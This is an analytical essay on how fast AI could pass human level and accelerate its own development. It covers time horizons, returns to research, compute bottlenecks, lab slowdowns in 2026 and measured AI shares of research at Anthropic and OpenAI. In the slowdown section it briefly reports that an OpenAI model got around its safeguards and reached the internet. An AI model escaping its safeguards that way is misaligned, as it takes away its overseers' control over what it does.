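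The horizon has lengthened faster than METR first found. In 2025 its researchers reported a doubling every seven months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially*. The January 2026 figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. METR has since corrected its method, which lowers recent values by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that level in spring 2026, so METR's chart can't show whether progress has slowed since then.

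Time horizons don't measure the human range either. A competent programmer who can do a one-hour task can often do a sixteen-hour task of the same kind, given two working days, and nothing on the scale corresponds to a beginner or to the best human. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that a model's time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is its ability, so each extra point of ability makes the horizon 40 times as long. This formula fits models, but it gives absurd results when applied to the lab's human positions. The top performer is 3.98 points above the average person, which would make the top performer's horizon about 2.4 million times as long. If the average person could manage a one-minute task, the top performer could manage one of four and a half years.

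### Why some crossings are slow and others fast

Calendar time is a poor measure of how far apart two levels of ability are, because people put far more work into some tasks than others. Early chess programs examined every possible sequence of moves up to a certain depth. Looking one move further multiplies the number of positions by about 35, so when computer speed doubles at regular intervals, search depth increases only at a steady rate. A reader of Slate Star Codex suggests this is why chess programs improved slowly and evenly.

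Developers scaled up language models faster than chips improved. Chollet and colleagues report that developers scaled up their basic models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. That is about 13 doublings, which would have taken twenty years at the traditional rate for chips of one every 18 months. A crossing of the human range could therefore be five times as fast as in the days of chess programs, even if the range were just as wide.

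During those years, more computing power alone did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. The best scores rose only to about 34%, while online workers averaged 77%. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% because it could spend much longer on each puzzle, at an estimated cost of $20,000 apiece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar jump in adding large numbers, which came when people prompted models to work step by step. A new method can take AI across much of the human range at once, even after years of slow progress.

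Complex tasks may take longer because a machine has to improve at every part of them. In 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. The cars reacted faster than people but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. A machine can spend years inside the human range without driving much like a human. Alexander still found it surprising that such different strengths and weaknesses so often averaged out to a human level.

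Test designers can make a crossing look faster than it was by choosing questions that AI can't yet answer. The University of Sydney (2026) describes how the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. Models were therefore bound to start with very low scores, however capable they were. This makes the early scores misleading, but it doesn't help later models overtake people.

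A test with a maximum score also compresses visible progress into a short period, because scores barely change while a model is too weak for the questions or once it can answer nearly all of them. We can estimate how much this matters for ARC-AGI-2 by treating the test as a chess opponent of fixed strength. Going from a score of 3% to 84.6% is then a gain of about 900 Elo points. Chess programs, which gained 42 points a year, would have needed 21 years for that, while models took nine months on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough, especially since a score of 3% is mostly noise, but it suggests that this compression can't explain most of the speed. The 900 points are less than half of the range from a chess beginner to Carlsen, so a rise from almost nothing to 85% may cover only part of the human range.

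Some gains may come from test questions in a model's training data rather than from ability. Information about a test can also leak through scores. Organisers used the same 100 private puzzles in four ARC-AGI-1 competitions and gave out about 10,000 scores, and competitors learned a little from each one about which changes helped. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every puzzle follows a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for it, and ARC Prize keeps the official test puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 private. These precautions make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the rise to 84.6%, though developers can still train models on similar public puzzles.

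AI can also cross the human range quickly without anything unusual happening near human level. The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing on the blog Freedom to Tinker, considers tasks on which AI's error rate falls exponentially while the human rate stays the same. On ImageNet, which roughly fits this pattern, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 4.5% in 2015, or about 31% a year. At that constant rate, going from an untrained person's 19% to a trained person's 5.1% takes 3.6 years, close to the three that AI Impacts found. AI Impacts adds that progress slowed after 2015, when few errors remained.

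Felten mainly argues that the benefits of AI can arrive suddenly even when the technology improves smoothly. If people make errors 5% of the time, they have no reason to hand the task to a program that makes errors 10% or even 6% of the time. Once the program's error rate drops below 5%, they switch, and most of the remaining gains follow soon after. People who notice only whether a human or a program does the work will see AI arrive all at once, although engineers may have seen the same rate of improvement for years.

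## What could slow AI at or near human level?

On some tests, AI has gone from far below the average person to far above within a year. Progress could still slow before AI surpasses people in general, or soon afterwards. Further improvements might become too hard to find, or developers might run short of chips or of human examples to train on. Companies and governments might also decide to stop. Some of these obstacles matter more for reaching superintelligence than for getting slightly past human level.

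### Ideas that become harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow as fast as Bostrom and Chalmers suggest.

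Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems that remain and not from the researchers working on them.

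He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. It is now likely to level off at around 11 billion.

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density takes many more researchers than it did in the early 1970s. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on their work, questions whether this is such bad news. Density had doubled about 25 times since then, making chips more than 30 million times as dense, so the added difficulty is hardly surprising. Density also grew far more than the number of researchers needed to double it.

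Bostrom got explosive growth from his formula by assuming that recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, falls in inverse proportion to a system's intelligence. He pointed out that computers had doubled in power about every 18 months, and supposed that the effort behind this had stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Correcting that mistake changes the result less than one might expect. If chip density doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold in that period. With an 18-fold rise in effort, Bostrom's formula then implies that recalcitrance fell in proportion to about 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, where I is chip density. If chips could do their own research and recalcitrance kept falling in this way, they would still improve faster than exponentially.

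Thorstad objects, more convincingly, that intelligence does not rise in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

The strength of this argument depends on how performance is measured. Every 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, does so, doubling every few months. But developers were also increasing their spending exponentially, so this doesn't show that AI could keep improving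 at that pace on a fixed supply of chips.

Thorstad says diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is about improvement that continues through many orders of magnitude. It therefore counts much more against a rapid takeoff to superintelligence than against AI overtaking the best human.

### Returns to research effort

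Both sides can agree that improvements get harder to find, but they disagree about whether AI's ability to find them would grow faster than the difficulty. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, frames this question in terms of the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Software is more efficient if it gets the same result with less computing power. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

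A simple model shows why r matters. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let A be the efficiency of the software and E the total research effort so far, with both starting at 1:

A = E^r

dE/dt = kA

Here t is time and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. In the second equation, effort accumulates in proportion to efficiency, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers.

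To double A, the researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to supply it. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next four are as follows:

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
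| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| **All five** | **34 months** | **60 months** | **372 months** |

Five doublings, which make the software 32 times as efficient, take less than three years at r = 2 and 31 years at r = 0.5. If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that any program could do. At r = 0.5, progress keeps slowing but never stops. The AI in this model starts out able to do all the work of human AI researchers, so even a low r does not prevent it from passing human level.

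Nobody has measured r well. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimate it for computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. Their ranges include values above and below 1. They conclude that accelerating progress is hard to rule out, but warn that their data on research effort and results are very imperfect.

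Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and they assume that both triple each year. But they also list other published estimates of how fast efficiency grows. If we put those into the same calculation and still assume that effort triples, we get very different values of r:

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
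|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.10 |

In the model above, the five doublings would take 33 months at the highest of these values and more than 160 years at the lowest.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what would happen once AI had automated AI research. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a critic objected that half the inputs to one of the paper's estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried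 that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. The simulation also relies heavily on the same earlier estimates of r as Forethought's previous paper on the subject, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

A high r doesn't guarantee acceleration if AI does only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. A laboratory could run ten times as many AI programmers and still have to wait for people to choose the experiments.

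Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying r by two other quantities. One is how much research effort rises with each gain in AI's ability, and the other is how much ability rises with efficiency. Progress accelerates on its own if the product exceeds 1. With r at 1 and their estimate of 6.5 for the effect of efficiency, the threshold is

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

so each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. From engineers' own reports, which they consider exaggerated, they calculate a rise of about 9% per point. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the effect seems to be getting stronger. Their conclusion depends on r, however. If r were 2.1, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the same reports would imply that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun.

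### Chips and experiments

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether most of their ideas work, and training takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of its products. If a laboratory suddenly had a million artificial researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to rapid self-improvement.

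*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, explains that the objection depends on whether research labour and computing power are what economists call gross complements. If they are, a large supply of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. A simple formula shows how severe this could be. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the computing power, both starting at 1, and suppose that

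rate of progress = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/C)

Suppose the rate of AI progress is 2LC/(L + C), where L is labour and C is computing power. If both start at 1, the rate also starts at 1. If L rises to 1,000 and C stays the same, the rate rises to only 1.998, and no amount of extra labour will bring it to 2. But if labour and computing power can partly replace each other, so that the rate is the square root of L × C, the same increase in labour makes progress almost 32 times faster.

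Whitfill and Wu tried to determine which picture is more accurate from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. Researchers can run plenty of experiments on the chips they have only if ideas that work on small models usually work on large ones too.

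The calculation also assumes that laboratories currently have about the right number of researchers for their chips. If computing power started at 100 instead of 1, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 92 times faster before the shortage of chips became the main limit. So even if chips are a bottleneck in the long run, AI could move well past human level first.

Daniel Eth and Davidson give another reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training in the past, so a laboratory that doubles its software's efficiency may be able to run twice as many experiments on the same chips. AI researchers that made such improvements would then ease their own shortage of compute.

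This reply is weaker if the best new methods work only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which AI's capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Here A is again the efficiency of the software, and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further, to 1,000, achieves nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to take advantage of the more efficient software. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that past improvements did favour large models. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models at the time. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

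Some parts of AI research may also be harder to speed up than others. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes only ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to make progress come in spurts. For example, AI might quickly improve the software that runs calculations on a chip, but if that software already runs at half the maximum possible speed, its speed can only double. Progress would then slow until AI got better at something else.

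More capable AI would earn more money to pay for chips, which might end a shortage, but factories, power stations and mines take years to build. Transistors are also approaching atomic size, and chips overheat if engineers push too much electricity through them. If AI progress depended on new hardware, the takeoff might take many years, though these limits wouldn't hold AI at human level in particular.

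### Learning from human examples

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, so we might expect them to become about as good as those people. For example, a model that perfectly imitated an average doctor would make an average doctor's mistakes.

Imitating human text limits a model less than it seems to. A model learns from more doctors than any student could meet, and it can combine their knowledge with that of chemists and statisticians. Text also records facts about the world, not just people's opinions. A model that learns to predict the next line of a medical report is partly learning how the disease progressed, regardless of what the doctor expected. Still, imitation alone helps little with problems that nobody has solved.

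Learning by trial and error has no such limit, and Go is the clearest example. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began with the rules and random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar program on human experts' games. That program was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day, so in this case imitating people well and playing well were different skills.

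Developers now use a similar method with language models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, typically spend part of their training attempting problems while a program rewards correct answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way without first giving it any worked solutions to copy. Its score on a set of American competition maths problems rose from 15.6% to 71%. R1-Zero had already learned from a vast amount of human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing.

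The same approach can produce better results than any people have published. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes work that Anthropic announced in October 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 designed circuits for quantum computers. The model proposed a design, an automatic evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, with no human input between rounds. According to the company, some of the circuits were at least ten times as efficient as published ones.

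A computer could quickly check the answer in all these examples, but it can't do that for a peace negotiation, a school reform or the choice of a research topic. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely to accelerate in areas such as mathematics and programming than in everything at once. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", which suggests that much apparent progress in methods has come from better training material. Where people have to supply that material, AI may improve only as fast as they can write it or judge the results.

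This is one of the better reasons to expect AI to linger near human level in some abilities, but not all. AI might eventually use its skill at checkable tasks to find ways to learn other tasks from fewer examples.

### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, criticized the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence depends on more than the brain. A mind develops in a particular body, among particular people and problems, and most of what we can do depends on tools, books and institutions that other people built. Few people with exceptionally high IQs make great discoveries, which suggests that circumstances limit them more than brainpower does. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names Chollet among the critics who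 expect such constraints, or diminishing returns, to prevent AI from rapidly escaping human control.

Chollet is right that a lone genius on a desert island would not build a computer, but an AI would start with our libraries, software and markets, and thousands of copies could work together as a research institute does. Differences between brains also matter a great deal, since a chimpanzee raised among people and books doesn't become a scientist. Chollet adds that science already improves its own tools and has attracted ever more resources, yet advances at a roughly steady rate. This is essentially the earlier argument about rising difficulty, and its strength depends on r.

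The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, disagrees that a single project could suddenly outrun everyone else. He thinks a capable mind consists of many useful tools and pieces of knowledge, which a society accumulates gradually and across many organisations. In 2011 he parodied the opposing view by imagining a "betterness explosion", in which somebody discovers a general theory of making things better and then quickly improves everything.

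The development of language models has given mixed support to Hanson's argument. Several companies have stayed fairly close in capability, as he would expect, and they learn from one another. But one general method, training larger models on more data, improved performance in law, translation and programming together, while his argument suggests each would need its own long series of advances. Hanson doesn't claim that AI will stop at human level. He expects machine intelligence to make the whole economy grow far faster than it does now.

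In his 2015 essay *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", criticises Bostrom and Yudkowsky for picturing a mind as something that pursues fixed goals as efficiently as it can. He prefers to think of intelligence as open-ended, with a mind changing its goals and its own structure as it interacts with the world. If he is right, people can't know in advance what a more intelligent system will become, and some of its growth may depend on experience it can't speed up. Like Bostrom, though, he expects AI to go far beyond human intelligence. Thorstad notes that in 2012 Goertzel and Richard Loosemore set 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence as the minimum that an intelligence explosion should produce.

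These three critics' points about surroundings support the modest conclusion that thinking faster helps less the more an ability depends on slow feedback from the world. A program can test a piece of code in a second, but to find out whether a drug is safe after five years, an AI has to wait five years or find a reliable way to predict the result.

### Stopping on purpose

Bostrom doubts that people would agree to stop AI at human level. In 2026 the leading American laboratories held back several times, which shows that AI development can be slowed, though nobody has yet stopped it for long.

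In August, OpenAI announced it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. The company says it lost ground to competitors because of this pause.

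Amodei went further on 30 November, in a second part of his essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to improving safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

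Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. This delays the feedback loop behind Bostrom's argument, in which each new AI helps to build the next one.

The delays were short given how fast AI is improving. At its recent rate, the best score on Epoch's index rises by less than two points in six weeks. Anthropic also continued its smaller experiments, and Amodei admits these will make up for some of the lost time.

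Amodei wants Congress to require longer waits. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the article, says he proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days in which no company could use a much more capable new model to improve its successor. A regulator could extend the period. With a 90-day wait, companies could use better AI to develop still better AI no more than about four times a year. Each round might still bring a large gain, but people would have some time to examine the results.

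None of these measures would hold AI at human level. OpenAI comes closest to proposing a fixed limit. On the day Amodei's second essay was published, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for a cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The cap would slow progress beyond human level, because companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before moving to a higher level. It would rise as safety methods improved.

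A cap also requires a way to measure a model's intelligence. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. It is also unclear how any single number could mark human level, because AI's abilities are so uneven. A law could instead set separate limits for different abilities, such as doing AI research without human help.

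A laboratory that slows down alone may let another overtake it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the rest of the industry, disagrees that the industry should slow down. American competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products could count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

Legislation would solve some of these problems, but it takes time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that nearly three years passed between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the passage of SB 53, California's fairly light AI transparency law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. At that speed, a law might pass in time only if takeoff is slow.

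Some critics suspect that the laboratories have selfish reasons for wanting rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would hurt its competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down would help the laboratories financially, since each new model costs much more than the last. Even if these critics are right, a slowdown could still work, because companies are more likely to keep to a limit that saves them money.

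Public opposition could slow AI whether the laboratories want it or not. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends heavily on chips, such protests could delay it as effectively as a law about AI.

To halt AI at human level, every leading developer, including those in China, would have to stop for years even though each could profit by continuing. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and the companies that paused intended to resume development.

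## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI now does much of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and its share rose steeply during 2026. If it contributed little, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to develop the next one would achieve little. It is less clear whether AI is improving much faster as a result, because most of the figures come from the two companies and usually measure work done, such as lines of code or hours of running time, rather than progress.

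### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and edit programs.

Anthropic counts the lines of code that it can trace to Claude. It thinks the resulting share may be slightly low, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code count too. Anthropic mentions no outside check of its count.

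In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and some months later he told an interviewer roughly that this had happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputed that claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. The dispute was about 2025, so it doesn't count against the figure for May 2026.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Claude also does jobs that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic didn't save that time, because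 nobody was going to spend it on those fixes.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects this is too high, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a broader METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite a 2025 study that found AI had made engineers less productive.

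In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the outside organisation METR examined evidence that Anthropic had published in February 2026. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but recommended that the company survey more staff, frame its questions differently and offer more finely graded answer options.

### The share of research that Claude leads

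In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

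For example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method reduces errors. At AL3, she would direct Claude closely as it wrote the code and ran the tests. At AL4, she would give Claude the question, monitor the work and read the answer. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem itself, develop a solution and put it into use. Anthropic found no work at AL5, but it rated more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above. AI therefore played a substantial part in nearly all of the work, although people still decided what to work on.

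Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate its own contribution, and written records can leave out what people worked out in their heads or in conversation. But a constant bias would have inflated the February figure too, so the rise is more trustworthy than the exact level.

Anthropic did the measuring itself, using a scale from Epoch. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. Those evaluators could then check the index.

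### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself the goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met this goal by its own assessment.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea still adds a full workday to the total.

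OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded, using an AI classifier to judge outcomes and grouping tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Those interventions may have ranged from a one-line correction to a complete change of plan. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have been those where success was hardest to define.

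Other records suggest that agents have removed some delays. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance fell. Researchers who run experiments are also running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. But the company's supply of chips grew a great deal over the same period, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

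High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity, because AI research has many other bottlenecks.

### From faster code to faster research

Speeding up most of a job makes the whole job faster by a smaller factor. Suppose that AI makes 80% of the work of developing a model ten times faster and the rest no faster. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 20 days for the part that AI can't speed up and 8 for the part that it can:

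overall speed = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times

Even if AI instantly did 80% of a 100-day project, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could go at most five times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share is ten times faster | Overall speed if that share is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
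| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

These are shares of the total work, not of the code. If researchers spent 30% of their time writing code and AI made coding ten times faster, their projects would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

The remaining work may also grow. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck because Claude produces so much code. If the 20 days in the example were all review, and the extra code doubled them to 40, the project would take 48 days, which is only about twice as fast as before AI.

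The same arithmetic explains how Claude can lead a quarter of Anthropic's research without greatly speeding it up. Suppose Claude makes the 26% it leads go ten times as fast, makes another 64% go one and a half times as fast, and does nothing for the last 10%. Research overall then goes about 1.8 times as fast. Those speeds are invented, but the result is compatible with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (its account of the model's abilities and risks), in which the company reports finding no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

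Anthropic argues that research could speed up a great deal even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. Most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and the company thinks setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5%, and AI made the rest ten times faster, research would go almost seven times as fast, as in the last row of the table. But the rest includes waiting for experiments to run, and faster programming doesn't shorten a two-week training run.

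### Goals that a computer can score

The companies' most impressive results come from tasks in which a computer can score each attempt. With every new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These results show that Claude has overtaken skilled people at this kind of work, but they don't mean that Anthropic can train its products 52 times faster, because the size of the gains depends on how inefficient the original code was.

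In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

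Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without giving them a score to improve. The lead researchers are at Princeton University, so this is evidence from outside the laboratories. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips to write a publishable paper on each question. It could search the web, but the original papers were not yet public, so it couldn't find the answers there. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

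The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

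The agents sent drafts of their papers to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats when they needed to design better experiments.

The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But these reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and both were confident in their scores, which were near the bottom of the scale. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out later and might do better.

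The rejections don't contradict Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research, because a person supervises that work, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS test worked alone for six days. A supervisor who checked their work after ten hours could have told them to use better data and return to the more ambitious idea. OpenAI's record of frequent interventions suggests that its researchers often have to give similar guidance.

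Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgment. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a session with Claude on a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It picked the model's proposal 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

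Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% win rate among the best evidence that AI research could accelerate. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the person's choice left room for improvement. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If real research contained equal numbers of both kinds, the models would win about 42% of the time. The models are clearly improving, but the test doesn't show that they have better judgment than the researchers.

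### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI can speed up research without causing the acceleration Bostrom describes. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, because each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index had recently raised research productivity by about 9%, less than the 15% their model requires.

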